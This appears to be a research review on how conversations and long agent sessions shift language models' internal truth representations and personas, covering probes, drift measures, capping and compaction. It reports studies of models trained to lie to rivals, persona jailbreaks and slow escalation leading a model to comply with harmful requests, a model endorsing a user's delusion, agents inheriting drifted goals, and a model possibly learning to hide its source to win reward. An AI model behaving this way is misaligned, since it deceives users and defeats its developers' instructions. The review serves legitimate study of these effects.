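*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the difference in the model's internal activations. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and asked two kinds of yes-or-no questions. Generic questions have answers that no conversation should change, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Topic questions are about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

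The researchers gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. Because they supplied the answers, they could also see how the model represented answers it would never have given. They trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was factual, using 90% of the generic questions for training and the rest for testing.

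Write φ(*q*, *a*) for the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, where a higher score means "more factual". For a set of questions,

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

where *a*⁺ is the factual answer and *a*⁻ is the other one. Suppose the factual answers to two questions score 2 and 1, and the false answers both score −1. The margin is 3 + 2 = 5. If the factual answers later score −2 and −1 while the false answers score 0 and 1, the margin is −2 − 2 = −4, and the probe now ranks both false answers as the more factual ones. If all four scores had simply fallen by 3, the margin would still be 5. This is useful because one of the conversations did lower the scores of true and false answers alike.

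### The opposite-day control

Developers train models to answer factually, so the factual answer is nearly always the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe could learn to detect either one. Lampinen and colleagues checked which one a probe detects by using a short conversation in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the reverse of every real answer. The conversation then includes two examples, and in one of them the model says the Earth is larger than the sun.

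After this, the probe scored false answers to science questions as more factual than true ones. Gemma was following the instruction, since its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 11.8%. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. A three-turn game is unlikely to have changed what the model takes to be true about sound in space, so the probe had probably learned to detect the expected answer.

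The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions and refitted the probe. This required a direction that marks factual answers whether or not the model is supposed to give them. They used this second probe for their main results.

### Two conversations that reversed the probe

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though Gemma had written the AI's side. The first was a published exchange about whether an AI model is conscious. The second, written by another model, shows an AI describing the power of chakras and eventually calling itself a god.

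The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for generic questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of these answers that were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
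| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | 0 |

A loss of probe accuracy can't easily explain the reversal. The researchers chose the layer where the probe best classified held-out generic questions, and they included the two conversations in that check. The reversal also appeared in almost every layer where a probe could reliably read factuality.

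The effect spread somewhat beyond the topic. After the chakra conversation, Gemma got over a third of the questions about its own identity wrong, perhaps because it had just been speaking as a god. The conversations did not have this effect on general science questions.

The question sets were small. The consciousness percentages are consistent with a set of 22 questions, with 19 correct before the conversation and 8 after. The answers counted as correct deny that the model is conscious, which some philosophers would dispute. Lampinen and colleagues added the chakra conversation partly because its correct answers should be less ambiguous.

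### Scripts, arguments and stories

Replaying a script doesn't show whether Gemma would have reached the same state by itself. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies, the probe's output reversed in much the same way.

They also tested a role-play conversation, written by a large language model, in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. Within a few turns, the probe's readings were changing back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In another test, they extended the chakra conversation with one exchange in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. This moved the chakra margin a long way back towards the true answers, but not above zero. Oddly, it also shrank the margin for generic questions, although Gemma still answered 94.8%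 of them correctly.

Stories in the context had much less effect than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the probe's readings, and a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious changed them only a little more.

Model size also mattered. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version showed little change, possibly because it is worse at taking in a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but they couldn't run the consciousness test on it because it was right only 52.2% of the time even with nothing else in its context.

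### Role-play or evidence?

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, in which the model's representations reorganise to fit whatever part it is playing without the model forming a new belief. Murray Shanahan, a co-author of the paper, had earlier argued that language models do not really know anything and later proposed role-play as a way to describe them.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat context as evidence instead. They suppose that a model learns many latent concepts in pre-training, meaning hidden patterns that could lie behind a text, such as the personality of its author. Each exchange makes some of these concepts more probable, and the model answers accordingly. Steering the model's activations changes how probable a concept is at the start. For one concept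 against its opposite, they propose

log odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α) + *am*

Here *b* is the starting log odds, *N* is the number of examples in the context that fit the concept, and *m* is the steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues fit the other constants to the model's behaviour. With α between 0 and 1, each further example counts for less than the one before.

If *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and there is no steering, the log odds are −4 plus the square root of *N*.

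| Examples in context | Log odds | Probability of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |

A model like this could look stable for several exchanges and then change quickly, even though the evidence had been building up all along.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of answers that fit a personality, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. But the cases they held out for testing were new strengths of steering, not new personalities. The result shows that the formula has the right mathematical form, but is weaker evidence that it could predict the effect of a new conversation.

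Their questions asked whether the model would say a certain thing, not whether a factual claim was true. The belief in their theory is therefore closer to a belief about which character is speaking. Someone who thinks the model is role-playing could accept the whole formula and add that the model uses the evidence only to infer which character to play.

The accounts make different predictions. If the model is playing a part, its representations should change when the part changes, and its earlier answers should return when the part ends. If the model treats the context as evidence about the claim itself, the effect of a long run of consistent text should be hard to reverse, and arguments on both sides should largely cancel out.

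The two-sided argument favours the role-play account, since the readings kept swinging as evidence for both sides built up. The criticism added at the end of the chakra conversation fits neither account well. One exchange undid much of the shift, which is too fast for a gradual accumulation of evidence, but part of the shift remained after the model had changed roles. The stories can't distinguish between the accounts, because openly fictional text is also poor evidence about the world.

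*Not One Belief* (2026), however, cites work by Sarkar and colleagues on two models that cooperate on a task through dialogue. An assertion by one model could shift the other's representation of whether a claim was true. This looks more like accepting a partner's claim than playing a character.

Steering is a problem for the simple form of the evidence account. In the formula, a given amount of steering changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the context contains, so context can't reverse its effect. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma towards answering "yes" to everything, and this worked when the context was empty. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made the model lean towards "no" on questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation caused no such reversal. The chakra result doesn't directly refute the account, because the two studies steered along different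 kinds of direction.

The role-play account predicts very little about what a probe will find if both an unchanged result and a reversed one can count as signs of role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompts, in-context examples and persona training could all make models speak as historical figures without substantially changing their internal representation of truth. It concludes that role-play is shallow. Lampinen and colleagues, however, found large internal changes and also explained them as role-play. The results may differ because speaking as a historical figure is an obvious performance, while the two conversations drew Gemma into making claims about itself.

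### Is the old knowledge still there?

One testable part of the role-play account is that the model retains its original knowledge. A reversed probe doesn't rule this out. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival in the test.

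A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at detecting the true value in conversations with rivals, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations could track either one. With rivals they are always opposite, so a score of 0.006 for detecting the true value is also a score of 0.994 for detecting the answer the model should give. A probe that Jayabahu fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value perfectly.

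The main experiment stated the value in the prompt, so the second probe may have been reading a stored copy. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe still recovered it perfectly in the later layers of an instructed Gemma model, although that model did not lie reliably. Recovering the value also doesn't show that the model uses it. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the recovered direction turned at most 2 of 1,000 lies into true answers.

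Lampinen and colleagues' second probe had some of this protection because they fitted it on both normal and opposite-day conversations. But opposite day only separates what is true from what the model is supposed to say, not from what the current speaker sincerely believes, since a person playing opposite day still knows the real answers. A probe that tracked the speaker's sincere beliefs would pass the opposite-day control, but its output would reverse when the speaker became a believer in chakras.

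A fairer test would fit the probe on many conversations in which the speaker sincerely holds false views, always labelling answers by what is true. If this probe could recover the truth about chakras after a new conversation, the model would still hold that knowledge in some form. If it couldn't, the case for a real change would be stronger, though a linear probe can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

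Context can change how a model encodes truth, as well as which claims it treats as true. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied four models with 3 to 12 billion weights. For each statement, they took the difference between a model's activations for a true response and for a false one, once with a passage of context and once without. The two difference vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers. They pointed in the most similar directions in the middle layers but never quite matched. A passage that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the vector further than one that agreed with it.

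A fixed probe aligned with the old vector measures only the new vector's component in that direction, which is the new vector's length times the cosine of the angle between the two. A turn of 60 degrees halves the reading, and a turn of more than 90 degrees reverses its sign. So part of a falling margin could come from the turn alone. A turn can't fully explain the result for Gemma, because the same probe still read general facts correctly after both conversations. The turn would have to affect statements about chakras but not statements about the vacuum of space.

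### Training a model to trust its prompt

How deeply a model believes what its context says also depends on how it has learned to treat context. Sutradhar and Roger designed prompt-conditioned SDF, an alternative to ordinary SDF, to make a model accept whatever facts its prompt contains. Each training document follows a tag that states the fact the document assumes. Because the documents cover many facts, the model can learn the general rule that whatever appears in the tag is known to be true. They tested this by putting facts in the tag that the model had never trained on.

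The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. Training on 10,000 facts raised Qwen3-8B's rate on simple questions from 0.09 to 0.86. OLMo-2-7B, trained in the same way, could make up explanations to defend a fact. Given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, it dismissed Apple's real origins in Cupertino as a confusion caused by a later rebranding.

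The 0.86 figure is for facts written by the same generator as the training facts. After 4,000 training facts, the rate was about 0.6 on facts from two public datasets and about 0.76 on the researchers' own. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so most of its apparent belief was following the tag.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the facts as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely in its output. The falsity readout counts how many of the top ten words mean something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count for Qwen3-8B right after it read the tag.

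| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF, trained on this fact | 0.006 | not reported |
| Ordinary SDF, trained on a different fact | 0.324 | not reported |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model represented the false fact as false before it generated any text, which is consistent with it merely complying with its prompt. After prompt-conditioned training, the readout for a false fact was almost the same as for a true one. Some of this drop may be a general loss of sensitivity, because the readout also fell for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones.

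When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the original model kept it in 0.6% of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47%. A model trained with ordinary SDF kept it more often than either. The readout also did not predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would keep (correlation 0.03). A model can apparently show no internal sign of doubt about a claim and still give it up when a user objects.

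The researchers then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised the share of conversations in which it held on to the fact to 55%. But the reward was nearly the same as the belief rate, and it covered the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against their own metric makes the results harder to trust. The warning doesn't apply to the rise from 0.09 to 0.86, which came before this stage.

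### How deep are trained and contextual changes?

Training has produced the deepest changes so far. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that emergent misalignment, a side effect of training, moved truth representations further than any kind of role-play. But the evidence on context is uneven, because researchers have tested different kinds of change in different ways.

| Source of the change | After a challenge | Internal reading |
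|---|---|---|
| One false system prompt (Slocum and colleagues) | Model often abandoned the claim | Ordinary probe read most claims as true, but a strict probe detected them |
| Fact in a tag, after prompt-conditioned SDF (Sutradhar and Roger) | Model kept the claim in 47% of conversations | Falsity readout close to zero |
| Ordinary SDF (Slocum and colleagues) | Model mostly kept the claim, unless it was very implausible | Strict probe missed the most plausible claims |
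| Replayed conversation (Lampinen and colleagues) | One exchange of self-criticism undid part of the shift | Probe reversed on the topic |
| Long political text (Geng and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested |

Internal measurements conflict even for a single false prompt. In Slocum and colleagues' study, the ordinary probe classified the claim in the prompt as true and the real fact as false, much like the reversal in Gemma. In Sutradhar and Roger's study, the original Qwen3-8B represented a false fact in its prompt as false. The first study used a prompt chosen for its persuasiveness, while the second put one bare sentence in front of a much smaller model. A persuasive page may change what a model represents as true when a sentence doesn't, or the first study's probe and the second's lens may measure different things.

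It is tempting to conclude from the first row of the table that drift from long reading must be shallow too. If the best of 20 prompts can't make a model hold on to a false oven temperature, why would a book change its politics in any lasting way? But the two experiments differ in at least three respects:

- **The claims.** Slocum and colleagues used false facts, most of which contradicted something the model had learned. A model that gives up 450°F has 350°F to return to. Many of Geng and colleagues' political questions have no agreed answer, and a model with only a slight leaning has much less to pull it back.
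- **The length.** A system prompt states its case once, while a book can argue for the same outlook over tens of thousands of words. On Bigelow and colleagues' account, this could take a model past the point where its answer changes. On the role-play account, length should matter less than whether the text gives the model a part to play.
- **The challenge.** Slocum and colleagues challenged the false claims directly, while Geng and colleagues never challenged the answers that models gave after reading.

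The comparison doesn't show that drift from reading is deep, either. The stories barely moved Gemma's probe, which is a reason to doubt that reading alone has much effect. But a political book, unlike a story, presents its claims as true, and the models in Geng and colleagues' study also had to summarise what they read.

A direct comparison would give the same model the same documents in context and in training. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents are about 500 tokens each, so 160 of them would fill 80,000 tokens, the length of the longest extract in Geng and colleagues' test of length. One group of instances would read these documents as material for an unrelated task. A second group would get a short system prompt stating the claim the documents support, and a third would read an unrelated text as long as the documents. One copy of the model would train on the same 160 documents,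 and another on the full 40,000. The claims should range from factual falsehoods to positions on open political questions, and each should also have a set of documents arguing the opposite.

Every group would then get the same questions, tasks and challenges. Repeated samples would measure noise, and an unrelated conversation in between would show what lasts. The researchers would also need a probe fitted on conversations where speakers sincerely hold false views. If the readers gave up their new answers as easily as the instances with a system prompt, and the probe still found the original answers, role-play would be the better explanation. If the readers' resistance grew with the amount they had read, and came close to that of the trained copies, it would be hard to argue that context changes only what a model says.

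## Does drift keep growing in long sessions?

Geng and colleagues stopped their conversations after ten rounds, but a coding agent may take thousands of steps in one session. If a model's beliefs shifted a little further with each exchange, they could change a lot over a long session. But the shift might also level off, or reverse as the work moves to other subjects.

Suppose we ask a model the same questions at several points in a session. Each time, we count how many answers differ from those of a fresh instance and subtract the number we would expect to differ by chance. The table gives invented results for each possibility.

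| Turns so far | Growth | Levelling off | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 10% | 19% | 8% |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| 80 | 40% | 20% | 1% |

A single measurement can't show whether drift keeps growing, levels off or is followed by recovery. Levelling off and recovery look the same after 10 turns, and growth and levelling off look the same after 40.

Nobody seems to have published a curve showing how far a model's factual or moral beliefs drift over a long working session. The closest studies track how well a model keeps to a goal, a persona or a set of instructions.

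### A model of drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They gave the same conversation to a test model and to GPT-4.1, which also had the user's original goal, and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to each next token. If *q*ₜ(*y*) is the test model's probability for token *y* at turn *t*, and *p*ₜ(*y*) is GPT-4.1's, the divergence is

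*D*ₜ = Σ *q*ₜ(*y*) · ln[*q*ₜ(*y*) / *p*ₜ(*y*)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the models give every token the same probability. Suppose there were only two possible tokens. If the test model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and GPT-4.1 gave each 0.5, the divergence would be 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37.

Dongre and colleagues describe the change from turn to turn as

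*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

where *g* is the systematic tendency to rise or fall, *η* is random variation and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the tendency from data, they fitted a straight line:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

If *b* is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above the estimated equilibrium, *D*\* = −*a*/*b*, and rise when it is below. The paper calls this a restoring force. At the equilibrium, the expected change is zero.

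With *a* = 6 and *b* = −0.5, for example, the equilibrium is 12. A model that starts at a divergence of 4 moves to 8, then 10, then 11, while one that starts at 20 moves to 16, then 14, then 13. If a reminder at every turn reduced *a* to 4, the equilibrium would fall to 8. If *b* were zero and *a* stayed at 6, divergence would grow by 6 every turn without limit.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The conversation lasted eight turns, with reminders of the original rules at turns 3 and 6. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The table gives the fitted values, which appear to come from the rewriting task.

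| Model | *b*, no reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | *b*, reminders | Equilibrium, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues write that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose. The fitted equation for Llama 3.1 8B also wouldn't settle at its estimated equilibrium of 17.6, because each turn multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 + *b*, which is −1.44 here. A model one point above 17.6 would be 1.4 points below it a turn later, then 2.1 points above it, and the swings would keep widening. The equation settles only if *b* lies between −2 and 0.

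A slope near −1 can arise without a restoring force. If divergence varies at random around a fixed average, an unusually high reading will usually be followed by one closer to the average. The fitted line will have a slope of about −1 and explain about half of the variance. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B are close to −1, and each line explains 49% of the variance.

Drift can keep growing even when the slope is negative. For example, a series that rises by one point per turn, with random variation of about two points, would have a slope of roughly −0.5 over eight turns, and the formula would give an equilibrium that doesn't exist. The study probably fitted each line to the seven changes between eight turns, because its rank correlations are all values that seven data points can produce.

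The averages from τ-bench are more useful. Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band over about ten turns, with no sign of rapid growth, and reminders reduced it by 6 to 12%. Another model, OpenAI's o1, rated how well the simulated customers kept to their goals and profiles. Reminders raised these ratings from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. But a stable rating below 3 out of 5 is not reassuring, since drift can stop growing at a level that is already too high.

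All of this concerns how well older open models keep to their goals. The measure could also miss a change of belief, because if the test model and GPT-4.1 both read the same persuasive text and shifted in the same way, the divergence between them would not change.

Temkit considers his results consistent with an equilibrium, because 50 earlier verdicts influenced his models' judgments no more than five did. His experiment comes closer to testing belief and covers longer conversations. However, Geng and colleagues found that behaviour kept shifting after stated answers had levelled off, so a plateau in stated answers may not mean that behaviour has stopped changing.

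### Drift that reverses

In some experiments, models have moved back towards their trained defaults. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a persona and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. The models followed the personas less closely over time, and their responses became increasingly similar to those they gave without a persona.

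Values can fade in the same way. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a prompt at the first turn made models, including Gemma 3 27B, favour or oppose benevolence. Over 100 turns without another such prompt, both effects drifted towards neutrality, and the opposition faded slightly faster. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that models expressed values strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, even when nobody had steered them.

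These results suggest that a text read early in a session may lose influence as other text accumulates, so that the model returns to its default. Whether this counts as recovery or drift depends on which position we wanted the model to keep. It would be recovery if the text had shifted the model's politics by accident, and drift if the text was a safety instruction from the developer.

Recovery also seems to depend on what else is in the context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when given a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it. A persona prompt at the start of a conversation makes up less of the context over time, whereas an agent that keeps acting on the wrong goal keeps adding examples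 of it.

Drift may also depend on an agent's existing values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies three potential reasons why coding agents break a rule in their system prompt: accumulated context, adversarial pressure, and a poor fit between the rule and the model's values.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured persona drift inside the model. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and used a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 responses. A second model judged whether each response fully adopted the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the responses that did, to get a vector for each role. They also computed a vector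 for the model's default behaviour. The axis is

*v* = (default vector) − (average of the role vectors)

The projection of a response's activations onto *v* measures how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. As a check, Lu and colleagues found the direction along which the role vectors varied most, and it was similar to the axis. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human life story or give itself another name, so moving along the axis changes behaviour.

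The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations of each type with each simulated user. The target models stayed within their normal assistant range when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Much of this movement seems to depend on what the user has just said rather than on steady accumulation. A statistical model given only the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that response had moved from the previous one. Practical questions and bounded tasks kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands for self-reflection moved them away from it. If the latest message matters most, drift grows because the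 conversation becomes more intense, and it should reverse when the subject changes.

The latest message also contains information about the earlier conversation, so these figures don't show that history is unimportant. A better test would put the same message after several different conversation histories.

In their case studies, Lu and colleagues found three sources of persona drift:

- **A single jailbreak.** A user tells the model to adopt a persona that will comply with harmful requests.
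- **Slow escalation.** A user pushes the model a little further at each turn of a long conversation.
- **Ordinary content.** The conversation goes wrong because of its subject, without any attempt to cause this.

In one example, Qwen gradually came to support a simulated user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of AI mind, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In a jailbreak example, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information, but a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the range typical of its assistant persona. Until then it had consistently complied with harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the runs.

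To prevent persona drift, the researchers used activation capping. It replaces the activation vector *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection onto the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 3. If the projection is 1, the formula raises it to 3 and leaves the rest of the vector alone. If the projection is already 4, nothing changes.

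Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using these same tests, so the benefit on new ones might be smaller. For slow drift, the only evidence that capping works is a few replayed conversations. Capping made Qwen more cautious in the conversation about AI minds, but Lu and colleagues didn't test whether it protects factual beliefs in general.

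### Persona drift in real coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer contexts in *ContextEcho*. The October 2026 version covers 57 real sessions that 29 people recorded while working with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points, the researchers copied the session, asked the model a question in the copy and then discarded it, so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

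The model answered 25 questions about itself, such as "Are we friends?" and "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3. A fully hedged answer, in which the model says it has no personal preferences, gets 3, while "Python", stated as a plain preference, gets 0. The drift gap is the score after filler text of the same length and structure minus the score after the real session. On the five questions about coding, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, a gap of 0.83.

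Ding and colleagues compared 23 models using one session of 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen had a gap of at least 0.30. The largest gap was 1.00, for Kimi K2.6, but it came from a single point in the session. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no drift. Claude had produced the original session, so most of the other models may have been picking up Claude's style rather than drifting through their own work.

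If drift built up slowly, the gap should start near zero and grow over hundreds of steps. The table gives the gap at six points early in the same session.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
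| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The three models that drifted did most of their drifting by step 25, though each figure is uncertain by up to about 0.5 either way. Sonnet 4.5 already had a large gap after one step, which is hard to describe as accumulation.

The full set of 57 sessions showed no growth either. With Claude Sonnet 5, the main test model, the gap was slightly larger in the first third of a session than in the last, by 0.041 points. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced about as much drift as the real history. The model seems to respond to being in the middle of coding work, whatever happened earlier.

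These measurements used a fixed-length window of each session, which could hide drift that builds up slowly. When Ding and colleagues gave the model the whole session up to each point, the average change from start to end was 0.01, but the confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18. Sonnet 5's average gap in the main run was 0.165, so its drift could have doubled without the test detecting it.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Across five judges, Sonnet 5's average ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so some found no drift. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. Tests of newer models in September 2026 gave a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 but only 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

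Ding and colleagues largely removed the measured drift with a short "anchor" of about 78 tokens. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then shows it how to answer a request with a single command. To test whether the anchor's content mattered, they also tried placebos with the same structure, such as a reminder to give bare unit conversions. The table gives average scores for Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

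| Text added to the session | Score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebos | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The same instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and a half of the anchor's improvement, apparently because any short, orderly exchange makes the model answer a little more formally. The anchor's content explains the rest, since the model is told it has no preferences and then asked about them. In Sonnet 4.5, the anchor raised the score to 3.00, compared with 1.47 after filler. This looks more like following a new instruction than returning to an earlier state.

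A reminder of the session's original goal worked less well, and its effect faded over the next 100 messages. For strict output formats, such as a table with exact columns, a placebo restored compliance just as well as the anchor did. Together with Dongre and colleagues' results, this suggests that reminders can correct behaviour they describe explicitly, but there is little evidence that they undo drift in general.

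### What compaction removes

Compaction, which replaces most of the conversation with a summary, did not fully reset drift in a study by Ding and colleagues. The average gap was 0.165, and it changed by an average of −0.03 across 169 compactions. The confidence interval, from −0.074 to 0.019, allows for anything from a slight increase to a reduction of almost half.

The drift may also have disappeared at compaction and come back before it was measured. In the session used for all 23 models, the researchers measured drift 100 steps after each compaction, and some models drifted after only 25 steps in a new session. Measuring drift right after compaction, before any new work, would help to show whether this happened.

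Compaction can have a larger effect on what a model believes about its task. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested how well summaries preserved 20 project constraints, such as a retry limit of 7 that a team had chosen after an earlier failure. After one round of compaction, 91% of the constraints were still correct and the rest were partly correct. After three rounds, 46% were correct and 53% were missing. The model replaced the missing constraints with its usual defaults and didn't express any doubt. This is the clearest example of drift growing with session length, although the cause is repeated loss of information rather than persuasion.

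Summaries of real coding sessions lose some kinds of information more than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from 44 such sessions and found that the summaries kept about 81% of them. The summaries dropped only 6.2% of the requirements for features, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has written, but the code may contain no trace of an instruction not to touch something.

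A summary can also keep a fact but weaken its influence. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) sampled 24 possible next actions from an agent with its full history, and 24 from the same agent with a summary. Recent events had less effect on the agent's choices after summarisation. The difference was greatest when the task was finished, because agents with a summary were more likely to keep working when they should have stopped.

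### Why the two persona studies disagree about coding

Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models in their assistant persona, while Ding and colleagues found that many models drift away from it during coding sessions. Ding and colleagues point out that their sessions are far longer. But length can't be the main reason for the different results if most of the drift appears within 25 steps.

The studies measured different things at different moments. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask personal questions and scored the wording of the replies. A model could behave like a normal assistant while fixing a bug and still name Python as its favourite language when asked.

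An experiment on Qwen3-32B supports this explanation. After part of a coding session, Qwen's activations had moved away from the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. Ding and colleagues steered the activations back, but Qwen's answers to the personal questions did not become more hedged, so the axis and the scores measure at least partly different properties. The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, though, because the activations had also moved.

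The studies also used text from different sources. Lu and colleagues' models wrote their own replies to simulated users, whereas Ding and colleagues gave most models a transcript from another model. The model matters too. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which stayed stable during coding in both, and Qwen3-32B, which had an average gap of 0.469 in Ding and colleagues' sessions. Applying both measures to coding sessions in which Qwen writes its own replies could separate these explanations.

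### Testing factual and moral beliefs over a long session

Neither persona study shows whether a model's factual or moral beliefs change. Ding and colleagues asked five factual questions as a control, including the capital of France and the product of 7 and 8, and found almost no drift. But we would expect beliefs about such basic facts to be among the last to change, so a model could pass this test even if its view on a disputed medical claim or a moral dilemma had changed.

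A better test would use questions that fresh instances answer fairly consistently but could plausibly come to answer differently. Some should relate to the session's subject and others should not. For factual questions, the researchers would need to work out in advance which changes in the answers would be justified by the evidence in the session. They should also give the model small tasks that depend on the same beliefs, in case its actions shift when its answers don't.

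Copying the session and asking questions in the copy would work well here. Each copy should contain everything the model would normally see, not a fixed-length window, and researchers should make one immediately after each compaction. For comparison, they would also need filler of the same length, shuffled sessions, and unrelated sessions. If the shuffled sessions changed the answers as much as the real ones, the order of events would matter little, and gradual persuasion would be hard to defend as an explanation.

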